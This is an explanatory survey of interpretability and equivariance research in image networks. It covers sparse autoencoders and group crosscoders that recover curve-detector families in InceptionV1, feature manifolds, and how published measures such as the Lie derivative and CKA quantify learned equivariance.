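In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the ideal case in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as a left-facing curve. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features.

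Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to represent curves in three orientations. The network can give each orientation its own direction:

| Curve at | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Turning the image by 120 degrees rotates the pair of activations by 120 degrees, so the layer is equivariant. But neuron 1 responds to the three curves with 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and neuron 2 responds with 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Neither neuron is a rotated copy of the other. Someone who inspected them one at a time would report no family.

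We can recover the family by taking the inner product of the activations with each of the three directions and applying ReLU. The curve at 0° gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). The other two curves give (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This works as long as the features are rarely active together. If curves at 0° and 120° appear in the same place, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the outputs for both curves drop from 1 to 0.5.

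### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them by rewriting each activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions in its dictionary, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is never negative. The encoder computes the $f_i$ from $x$ with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero on any one input.

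For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not classify, split into brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. So at least some of the neurons that the manual search left unclassified do contribute to families.

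To find curve features, Gorton used the computer-drawn curves from *Curve Detectors*. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron preferred, filling several of the gaps on the radial tuning plot. Gorton plots only some of the new features and doesn't say how many there are, so we can't tell from the paper how complete or evenly spaced the enlarged family is.

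The method split the double curve neuron into two single-curve features and a small double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the method. In two further runs with a higher sparsity penalty, it weakened and the single-curve features grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

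Another gap in the coverage is that Gorton trained only on the branch of mixed3b with 5 by 5 windows, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. Later runs on the whole layer contradicted this. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on that branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the error matters less for them than for other families. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of superposition across layers.

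### The group crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features and leaves the researcher to work out which are copies of one another. Gorton tried to automate this step with the group crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that matches features between layers or between models. The group crosscoder instead matches them between transformed versions of one image, using 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. It builds each training example as follows:

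1. Pass an image $I$ through InceptionV1 and choose ten positions in mixed3b, favouring those with large activations and staying inside a circle to avoid the corners.
2. Transform the image in all 32 ways and pass each version through the network.
3. Undo the transformation on each grid of activations, so that a given position always covers the same part of the picture.
4. At each chosen position, join the 32 activation vectors end to end.

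If $a(I)$ stands for the activations at one position, the input is $x_0 = a(I)$, from the untransformed image alone, and the target is $x = [a(gI) : g \in G]$, with one block for each transformation. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x_0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x_0) + b_d,$$

and training minimises the average over examples of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert.$$

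Here $W_{d,i}$ is the dictionary vector of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Multiplying each activation by the length of its vector prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

The four edge detectors from the toy example make this concrete. With quarter turns as the group, the input is (3, 1, 0, 0), and the target is all four rows of the original table end to end. Two features are enough to produce it:

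$$\begin{aligned}\text{right edge:}&\quad (1,0,0,0 \mid 0,1,0,0 \mid 0,0,1,0 \mid 0,0,0,1)\\ \text{top edge:}&\quad (0,1,0,0 \mid 0,0,1,0 \mid 0,0,0,1 \mid 1,0,0,0)\end{aligned}$$

Three times the right-edge vector plus the top-edge vector gives the target exactly. The two edge vectors have inner product zero, so comparing them directly shows no similarity. But if we move the first block of the right-edge vector to the end, the two vectors become identical.

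This is how the method represents a rotation. Write $r$ for one rotation step, $s$ for a flip, and $sr$ for a rotation followed by a flip. With four rotations, one step shifts the blocks in both halves of the vector:

$$[e, r, r^2, r^3 \mid s, sr, sr^2, sr^3] \;\to\; [r, r^2, r^3, e \mid sr, sr^2, sr^3, s].$$

A flip exchanges the halves. It also reverses the order of all blocks but the first in each half, because flipping an image and then turning it clockwise has the same effect as turning it anticlockwise and then flipping it:

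$$[e, r, r^2, r^3 \mid s, sr, sr^2, sr^3] \;\to\; [s, sr^3, sr^2, sr \mid e, r^3, r^2, r].$$

In Gorton's description, the flip reverses only the half that ends up second. Applying it twice would not restore the original order, although flipping an image twice restores the image. This may be a slip in the description. If the code does the same, it will make the scores for mirrored features too low without affecting those for rotated features.

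The similarity of two features is the best match over the whole group:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos(f_i,\, g f_j),$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ now stand for the dictionary vectors, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Gorton turned these scores into a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to place similar items close together. The features formed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to the families Olah and colleagues had proposed. Within the cluster of divots and corners, they ran from angular to curved.

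### Reading a block similarity plot

The same dictionary vectors show when each feature repeats. Gorton cut a vector into its 32 blocks, computed the cosine between every pair of blocks, and plotted the results in a square grid. One quarter of the grid compares rotations with rotations. The diagonal of that quarter is always 1 because it compares each block with itself. Cells further from the diagonal compare blocks that are further apart in angle.

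With steps of 45 degrees, one row for an idealised curve and one for an idealised line might look like this:

| Feature | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Line | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each later row is shifted by one place. For the curve, the only bright stripe is the diagonal, so the feature repeats only after 360 degrees. The line has two more stripes, one on each side of the diagonal, where blocks differ by 180 degrees. A hatched texture would add stripes every 90 degrees, and a rotation-invariant feature would fill the whole quarter.

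The quarters of the grid that compare rotations with flips can distinguish mirror symmetry from rotation. They should contain a bright stripe running in the opposite direction for a simple arc, whose mirror image is also one of its rotations, but no such stripe for an S-curve.

### What counts as evidence from a crosscoder

The stacked target is equivariant for every network, including an untrained one, because replacing $I$ with $hI$ gives $[a(ghI) : g \in G]$, which only reorders the blocks. The stripes for a line have a similar explanation, since a line looks the same after half a turn and any network therefore gives it the same activations. The plot thus shows the symmetry of the pattern a feature responds to, and neither the stripes nor a high $S_{ij}$ measures how simply the layer's activations transform.

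The real evidence of a family comes from the encoder. It receives only the untransformed image, so it can have separate features for a curve and its rotated copies only if the layer represents them in distinguishable directions. Gorton does not report how many of the 16 orientations have a matching feature or how accurately the crosscoder predicts the transformed activations. A convincing result would include both figures, along with the same figures for a network with random weights, which are also missing.

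The families were identified by eye, from clusters in one layer of a network from 2014. Gorton found them clearer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but mapped the autoencoder's features using plain cosine similarity, without maximising over the group. Some of the difference may therefore come from how similarity was measured, even if both methods found much the same features.

### Building the symmetry into the autoencoder

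The group crosscoder's dictionary grows in proportion to the size of the group, since every feature needs a block for each transformation. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by learning one orientation-free dictionary and a separate matrix $M$ for the effect of a quarter turn. Training pushes the autoencoder to give the same feature activations for an image and its rotated copies. Training separately fits $M$ so that applying $M$ to the network's activations for the original image $p$ times predicts its activations after $p$ quarter turns.

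The fit of $M$ is the part that tests the network, and the high scores need a baseline. They measure how well $M$ predicts the transformed activations as a whole, including everything that rotation leaves unchanged. The last column below removes that part by calculating how much of the error of assuming no change $M$ eliminates:

| Network | Score with $M$ | Score assuming no change | Error removed by $M$ |
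|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, artificial shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| MLP, artificial shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, artificial shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| CNN, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

In the small CNN and MLP trained on the artificial shapes, a single matrix describes almost all of rotation's effect on the activations. In the larger pretrained networks, much of the score comes from activations that barely change, and the matrix captures about a third to two thirds of the rest.

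On all three datasets, classifiers trained on the equivariant autoencoder's features were more accurate than those trained on features from the other dictionary methods, including the group crosscoder, although the equivariant versions often reconstructed the activations less well. Building the symmetry into a dictionary can evidently make it more useful. But because training makes the dictionary's features invariant to orientation, their invariance is not evidence that the network has learned anything about rotation.

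### Ten detectors or one continuous curve

As a curve in an image turns through 360 degrees, a layer's activations trace a closed loop. The loop could consist of a few separate features, each active over part of the rotation, or it could be one feature whose value includes an angle. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of this kind in activation space a feature manifold. If InceptionV1's curve detectors are samples from a manifold, the number of them isn't meaningful, because the manifold contains a continuous range of such features.

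Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, which contains no separate features. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into the same number of overlapping arcs, with one feature detecting each arc.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Four directions at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, but a point halfway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. If neighbouring directions are $\delta$ degrees apart, the total at the halfway point is $1/\cos(\delta/2)$. This total falls to 1.08 with 8 directions and to 1.01 with 24, so extra features keep lowering the penalty. The features' positions on the circle are arbitrary, because rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves the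 loss on a uniform circle unchanged. The "missing" curve features that fill gaps between neurons are therefore what an autoencoder with spare features would produce from a continuous curve.

This may not happen in every network. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped adding arcs early. Real curve activations also vary in strength, and the study does not establish how often the problem arises in practice.

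The pieces can overlap as well as being arbitrary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. It may use a small fixed set of directions for the whole manifold, divide it into nearly separate regions, or spread it over many redundant, overlapping features. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly found the third. They could not tell which features belonged together by comparing the features' directions, but they could by checking which features were active together. They tested this on only three manifolds, with three features each. For curves, people recognise the pieces as a family because they know what a rotated curve looks like. They could easily mistake a less familiar family for a set of unrelated features.

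In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped the dictionary's directions into blocks so that a single block can represent a whole manifold. Their method limits how many blocks are active at once, but lets the directions inside an active block take any values. On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

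In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues split its response into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. To check that the second and third were not artefacts, they passed a response with only the first harmonic, plus matched random noise, through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried 0.04% each, so the network does produce them.

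If the harmonics occupy separate planes, the response follows a simple linear rule for every angle. For example, a turn of 18 degrees advances the first harmonic by 18 degrees, the second by 36 and the third by 54, whereas no reordering of ten detectors can describe that turn. Fel and colleagues also suggest that families which repeat after 180 degrees read the second harmonic. That would explain line detectors, but it still needs to be checked whether those neurons' weights pick out that plane.

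Ten separate detectors also produce these harmonics, so the harmonics don't show that the curve is a single feature. In the idealised family of ten from earlier, each detector's response is 10 at its preferred orientation and 6 at 36 degrees on either side. The strength of harmonic $\omega$ across the family is $10 + 12\cos(36°\,\omega)$, which gives 19.7, 13.7 and 6.3 for the first three. These carry 63%, 30% and 6% of the variance, close to the measured shares. Any family of overlapping, fairly narrow tuning curves will contain several harmonics, and the noise test doesn't rule out this alternative.

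Blocks also reveal structure that rotating photographs would not. In DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. They then rendered twelve objects while moving the sun around each, and found one block that tracked the brightness of the scene and another that tracked the cast shadows, whatever the object was. Testing equivariance to the sun's movement requires a renderer, because no operation on the finished image reproduces the change.

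Retraining would help to separate the two accounts of the curve family. If dictionaries of different sizes, started from different random weights, keep finding curve features at the same orientations, the network probably favours those orientations. If the orientations change each time and the number of features grows with the dictionary, the divisions come from the method. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such arbitrary divisions could partly explain why sparse autoencoders give different results between runs. The weights into the next layer offer a separate check, since later neurons might take input from a few fixed orientations or in smoothly varying amounts from the whole loop. Fel and colleagues' analysis of InceptionV1 is statistical and doesn't test this.

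## Measuring how equivariant a whole network is

Studying families and circuits one at a time doesn't show how much of a layer follows the symmetry. For that, we need a measure that covers all of the layer's activations. Suppose four edge detectors, in the order right, top, left and bottom, have activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2). If they were exactly equivariant, turning the image a quarter turn anticlockwise would move each value to the next detector, giving (0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). If the network instead produces (0.25, 0.85, 0.2, 0.1), two activations are off by 0.05, so the squared error is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

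### What to compare the error with

A squared error of 0.005 means little by itself because the scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary. If we multiplied these activations by 10 and divided the next layer's weights by 10, the network would compute the same function, but the squared error would rise to 0.5. Dividing the error by the squared norm of the original activations, which is 0.90 before the rescaling and 90 after it, gives 0.0056 in both cases.

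A relative error also needs a baseline. The simplest baseline assumes that the activations don't change, which gives a squared error of 0.865. Including the shift lowers this to 0.005, a reduction of 99.4%. If every activation were larger by 10, both squared errors would stay the same, but the squared norm would rise to 428.9. The relative error would then be 0.00001 with the shift and 0.002 without it, so the detectors would look both almost perfectly equivariant and almost perfectly invariant. Comparing the two squared errors with each other avoids this problem because the added constant cancels out.

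Networks that hardly respond to their input cause the same problem in practice. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, compared the class probabilities that CNNs gave to images and to rotated copies. The probabilities changed less in untrained CNNs with random weights than in trained networks, including those with built-in rotation equivariance. They then compared the activations that feed the classifier, dividing each difference by the average distance between the activations of different images. On this measure, the untrained networks were clearly the least invariant.

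Recent studies also use untrained networks as the baseline for built-in equivariance. *REViT-v2* (2026) reports the error of a randomly initialised vision transformer on 1,024 ImageNet images. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) gives normalised errors before and after training, for ordinary networks and for versions with built-in equivariance.

### What each measure assumes about the action

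The example assumed the shift was known. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance how a hidden layer's activations should transform, and published measures differ in how they handle this.

One option is to fix the action beforehand and sample transformations. Kvinge and colleagues do this for hidden layers by rotating each channel's grid of activations and keeping the channels in the same order. They trained ten ordinary CNNs on rotated handwritten digits. Apart from a small jump at the start, the hidden layers' equivariance didn't increase during training, although the final layers became more invariant. They concluded that such networks don't learn equivariance layer by layer, but acknowledge that this conclusion covers only the simple action they tested. Four perfect edge detectors would also fail this test, because a quarter turn moves each response to a different channel.

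Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, also sampled transformations, and tested one CNN and one vision transformer. They concluded that data and augmentation affect equivariance more than architecture does. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, objected that sampling only whole-pixel shifts, as that study did, misses errors due to aliasing. They too fixed the action in advance, but used infinitely small transformations.

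A second option is to search for the matching channel. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, score channel $c$ by

$$\max_{c'}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(g\,x)_c,\ g\,f(x)_{c'}\big),$$

where $g$ moves positions within each grid on the right-hand side. A second score, which they call invariance, compares each channel only with itself. If the first score is much higher than the second, the transformation moves responses between channels, as in a feature family.

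They use correlation because cosine similarity depends on the average activation. For example, the grids (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine similarity 0, but adding 10 to every value raises it to 0.995. Their correlation is −1 in both cases. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on correlation.

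Taking the maximum over many channels gives a better match than using a single channel, even if all the channels are unrelated. The best match may also differ from one angle to the next, so a high score doesn't show that the mappings between channels form a group action.

Lenc and Vedaldi fit a linear map from the activations for the original images to those for the transformed images. They count a feature as invariant if the map sends it approximately to itself. The map can describe permutations, rotating pairs and features spread over many neurons, but it overfits easily.

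*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) trains one predictor to identify the transformation from the activations and another to predict the activations after the transformation. The results can differ. For example, if a network gave each image unrelated activations at every angle, a predictor might learn to recognise the angle without being able to predict the activations at another angle.

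This matters for studies that use only one of the tasks. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) reports that a new training method raised the score for predicting rotation from the features of iBOT, a vision transformer, from 0.238 to 0.937. The features evidently gained information about rotation, but the higher score doesn't show that they transform by a simple rule.

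Some measures avoid specifying or fitting the action. Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), the geometric measure from their experiment with relabelled outputs. It starts from the Gram matrix of the activations for a set of images, after subtracting the mean. If $K$ is this matrix for the original images and $K'$ the one for the transformed images, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

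Shifting the four edge activations in the same way for every image leaves all inner products unchanged, so the score is 1. The same holds for any rotation or reflection of the activation space. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance under such actions, but a score of 1 does not prove equivariance.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures how well linear combinations of positions in the original activations correlate with those in the transformed activations. Its equivariance score is high if the information about positions survives the transformation, and its invariance score is high if that information also stays in the same positions. The method treats each channel of each image as a separate observation, so it relies on each channel representing the same feature before and after the transformation. Schlesinger and colleagues found that it fails when a transformation mixes channels,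 which means it could miss a family of rotated detectors.

*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) looks for transformations that leave a network's output $F(x)$ unchanged. It searches for a matrix $A$ such that moving any input $x$ slightly in the direction $Ax$ doesn't change $F$, which means $\nabla F(x)\cdot Ax = 0$. For $F(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the gradient is $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, and the matrix for a small rotation gives $Ax = (-x_2, x_1)$. Their dot product is zero everywhere, so the method finds that $F$ is invariant to rotation. It can't detect symmetries that change the output in a predictable way. When Schlesinger and colleagues gave it an exactly equivariant set of features, it found no symmetry.

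| Measure | Assumed action on the activations | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kvinge and colleagues | Grids move, channels stay in place | Rotated copies in different channels |
| Gruver and colleagues | Fixed in advance, for tiny transformations | Mirror symmetry |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | Grids move, the best-matching channel counts | Features spread over several channels |
| Lenc and Vedaldi | Any linear map, fitted to data | Regular rules that are not linear |
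| CKA (Schlesinger and colleagues) | Any rotation or reflection, left unspecified | Other linear maps, and aliasing |
| SEIS (Lin and colleagues) | Linear mixing of positions | Mixing of channels |
| LieGG (Moskalev and colleagues) | None, since the output should not change | Equivariance without invariance |

### The Lie derivative

Let $T_t$ be a transformation of the image by an amount $t$, such as a rotation by $t$ radians, and let $T'_t$ be the matching action on the output. Gruver and colleagues transform the image, run the network and undo the transformation on the output. The result is $(T'_t)^{-1}f(T_t x)$, which equals $f(x)$ for every $t$ if $f$ is equivariant. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it starts to change:

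$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\,(T'_t)^{-1} f(T_t x)\right|_{t=0}.$$

Take two neurons that measure horizontal and vertical contrast, but suppose that the second is too weak by a factor $a$. An edge at angle $\theta$ then gives $(\cos\theta,\ a\sin\theta)$. Rotating the image changes this output at the rate $(-\sin\theta,\ a\cos\theta)$, and undoing the rotation adds $(a\sin\theta,\ -\cos\theta)$. The Lie derivative is their sum,

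$$\big((a-1)\sin\theta,\ (a-1)\cos\theta\big),$$

whose length is $|a-1|$ at every angle. It is zero when the two neurons are equally strong.

To summarise the error in one number, Gruver and colleagues define the local equivariance error (LEE) as the average of $\lVert\mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2$ over the data, divided by the number of outputs. In the example with $a = 0.8$, the LEE is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. If the Lie derivative is exactly zero for all inputs, equivariance also holds for large rotations, because a large rotation consists of many small ones. The method can't test for mirror symmetry, because mirroring is not a series of small rotations or shifts. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the measure to networks that should work at different sampling rates.

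The choice of $T'_t$ matters. If we wrongly assumed that the two contrasts should stay constant, the Lie derivative for perfectly equivariant neurons would have length 1, as large as the output itself. Something like this happened when Schlesinger and colleagues applied a version of LEE to networks that process sets of points. They assumed an unchanged output and divided by the size of the features, which Gruver and colleagues do not do:

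| Network | LEE, divided by feature size | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation equivariance built in | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| MLP, trained with rotations | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| MLP, trained without rotations | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| MLP, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

Lower values should mean more equivariance, but this version of LEE ranks the equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network scores low because its features are nearly constant. These results give good reason not to assume invariance in hidden layers, but they don't undermine LEE for class probabilities, which should stay the same when an image shifts.

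### Dividing the error among layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. Let a network consist of two layers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with actions $T'_t$ on the hidden activations and $T''_t$ on the output. Inserting $T'_t(T'_t)^{-1}$, which changes nothing, gives

$$(T''_t)^{-1} f_2\big(f_1(T_t x)\big) = (T''_t)^{-1} f_2\Big(T'_t\,\big[(T'_t)^{-1} f_1(T_t x)\big]\Big).$$

The expression in square brackets is the one that defines the Lie derivative of $f_1$. The rest has the same form for $f_2$. Differentiating at $t = 0$ therefore gives

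$$\mathcal{L}(f_2\circ f_1)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f_2)(f_1(x)) + J_2\,(\mathcal{L}f_1)(x),$$

where $J_2$ is the matrix of slopes of $f_2$. Each layer contributes its own error, which later layers then amplify or shrink.

Errors from different layers can cancel. If the first layer has an error of 0.02, and the second layer triples it to 0.06 and adds an error of −0.05, the total error is only 0.01. Gruver and colleagues add up the sizes of the contributions, which gives 0.11 here, so their breakdown shows where errors arise but does not sum to the network's actual error.

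The hidden action $T'_t$ cancels out of the total error but not out of each layer's contribution. If a layer contains a perfect family of rotated detectors and we assume that its channels stay in place, we would find an error in that layer and an opposite one in the layers after it. This makes the layer-by-layer breakdown harder to interpret for rotation than for translation, which doesn't require channels to change places.

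In the CNNs that Gruver and colleagues examined, much of the translation error came from downsampling and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which replace attention with dense layers), the largest share came from cutting the image into patches, and the rest came about equally from the other nonlinear layers.

They argue that aliasing is the main cause, and prove how much translation error it introduces. For a shift along one axis, a wave with $n$ cycles across the image and strength $H_n$ contributes

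$$(2\pi)^2 H_n^2\,\big(\mathrm{Alias}(n)-n\big)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Alias}(n)$ is the number of cycles it appears to have after sampling. With four samples, a wave with three cycles looks like a wave with one cycle that moves the opposite way, so $\mathrm{Alias}(3) = -1$ and the last factor is 16. A wave with one cycle keeps its frequency and contributes nothing.

Gruver and colleagues do not use this formula to calculate a percentage for trained networks. Their case for aliasing rests on how the error in ResNet-50 was divided among its layers, which was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for translation. If the fixed orientations of convolutional filters were the main cause of rotation error, convolutions should account for more of the error under rotation than under translation. The similarity supports their explanation, but we can't tell from it what share of the error would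 disappear without aliasing.

### Equivariance and accuracy in 410 classifiers

Gruver and colleagues computed LEE for 410 pretrained image classifiers under translation, rotation and shearing. More accurate models had lower LEE under translation. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in this error between CNNs and the transformers and Mixers. The result held with two other measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels.

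Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If a classifier is right on 90% of images and on 90% of their shifted copies, it must predict the same class for both in at least 80% of cases. At 60% accuracy on both, the minimum is only 20%. An accurate classifier therefore has to be fairly invariant at its output, whatever happens in its hidden layers.

Confidence may also affect LEE, because Gruver and colleagues use class probabilities as the outputs. Suppose a two-class classifier's score, before conversion to a probability, changes by 0.1 per pixel of shift. A probability of 0.5 then changes by about 0.025 per pixel, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.001. Once squared, these changes differ by a factor of more than 600. A model could therefore improve its LEE by becoming more confident, without any change in its features. One of the alternative measures depends only on whether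 the predicted class stays the same, so confidence probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

Training mattered at least as much as design. Adding Zhang's blurring to a ResNet-50 reduced its equivariance error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes had greater effects. One successful recipe relied heavily on Mixup, which blends images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Neither has an obvious connection to equivariance. All types of model were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on unfamiliar data such as medical images. This gap was about as large for CNNs as for transformers.

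Gruver and colleagues also tested whether training can replace built-in rotation equivariance. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated to all angles. Its error rate was 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed to handle rotation. This is good evidence of learned invariance, but only at the output and on a simple dataset.

### What affects equivariance in the hidden layers

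Bruintjes and colleagues varied the task, the augmentation and the network size one at a time, so their results are easier to interpret causally than those from a comparison of pretrained models.

To test how the task affects equivariance, Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer CNN on three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. One kept the digits upright, another rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees, and in the third the network also had to identify the rotation. The researchers left out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of rotational symmetries. Rotation equivariance was about the same for all three versions until the last part of the network. In the early and middle layers, it was much higher than invariance, which the researchers attribute to rotated copies of features in separate channels.

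That would match what Olah and colleagues saw in InceptionV1. But each layer had 20 channels, and the best match among 20 will usually beat a single comparison by chance. Bruintjes and colleagues checked their measure on hand-built networks but gave no scores for untrained ones. The similar scores on all three datasets could mean that CNNs learn rotated features whatever the task, or that part of the score comes from taking the best match.

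To test the effect of augmentation, they trained ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 and measured translation equivariance. Random crops, which shift the image, raised it in the middle and late layers and at the output. RandAugment, which applies a variety of random changes, did too. Horizontal flips had no clear effect, and CutMix reduced equivariance in the middle layers.

To vary capacity, Bruintjes and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in another CNN by 1, 2, 4 or 8. Wider networks had less translation equivariance in their hidden layers but were equally invariant at the output. Taking the maximum favours networks with more channels, so it can't explain why the wider ones were less equivariant. They suggest that small networks learn equivariant features because they have to represent images efficiently. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models are more equivariant, but they measured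 this at the output, so the two results are compatible.

Equivariance is less strongly correlated with accuracy inside the network than at its output. Across six ImageNet models, Bruintjes and colleagues found an almost perfect rank correlation between accuracy and translation equivariance at the output, and some correlation in the early and middle layers. An earlier version of the study, *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022), reports correlations before the final pooling step of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for translation and around 0.1 for rotation. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the evidence that equivariance inside the network improves accuracy is weak.

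### Are vision transformers or CNNs more equivariant?

Gruver and colleagues report that trained vision transformers can be more translation-equivariant than CNNs, while Bruintjes and colleagues found more translation equivariance in CNNs. They measured different things:

| | Gruver and colleagues | Bruintjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the difference appears | Class probabilities | Early and middle layers |
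| Shifts | Infinitely small | 1 to 32 pixels along the diagonal |
| Models | 410 | Four CNNs, one transformer, one Mixer |
| Comparison | At equal accuracy | Without adjusting for accuracy |

The studies largely agree where they overlap. Motyka reports that the transformer and the Mixer were about as translation-invariant as the CNNs at the output, although they scored lower in the hidden layers. Gruver and colleagues' breakdown shows that transformers introduce a large error when they cut the image into patches, before any other layer acts.

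Part of the gap in the hidden layers may come from how the measure handles coarse grids. When a layer's grid is smaller than the image, Motyka rounds the shift in that layer down to a whole number of cells. The transformer's patches are 16 pixels wide, so an image shift of 15 pixels counts as no shift. Of the 32 shifts, only those of 16 and 32 pixels need no rounding, and the average rounding error is 7.5 pixels. In a CNN layer that has halved the image once, 16 of the 32 shifts need no rounding and the average error is half a pixel.

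The transformer's grid really is coarse, so its lower score isn't simply an error, but the score doesn't measure how well the transformer has learned to handle shifts smaller than a patch. CNNs also have coarse grids in their later layers, which could be why the difference appears mainly in the early and middle layers. A fairer comparison would use interpolation to apply fractional shifts at layers where both networks have grids of the same size.

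The results for rotation also differed between hidden layers and outputs. The transformer had less rotation equivariance than the CNNs in its hidden layers but the most after the final pooling. Among the CNNs, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3 had the highest scores in the hidden layers and the lowest at the output. Invariant outputs therefore do not require highly equivariant hidden layers, at least by this measure.

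### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gruver and colleagues' survey predates current vision models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, and newer studies cover far fewer networks. Lin and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100, using small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data.

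In a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues found that training on transformed images raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. Kvinge and colleagues found no lasting gain in hidden-layer equivariance from such augmentation. These results may not conflict, because Lin and colleagues allow a flexible mapping between positions and rotate images by at most 15 degrees, while Kvinge and colleagues fix how rotations act on the features and rotate by multiples of 45 degrees.

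Schlesinger and colleagues compared CNNs, vision transformers and other networks on six kinds of task, including recognising images and predicting fluid flow, with ten runs of each. Augmentation raised CKA in the last layer on most tasks, but not when the networks coloured black-and-white images. The researchers suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position.

We can learn little about aliasing from their results, because CKA doesn't detect it. When they discarded positions from a layer without blurring first, the error on a measure that uses the known action rose 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217. When they blurred first, it rose only to 0.153. A network can therefore have high CKA and still make the errors that Gruver and colleagues consider most important.

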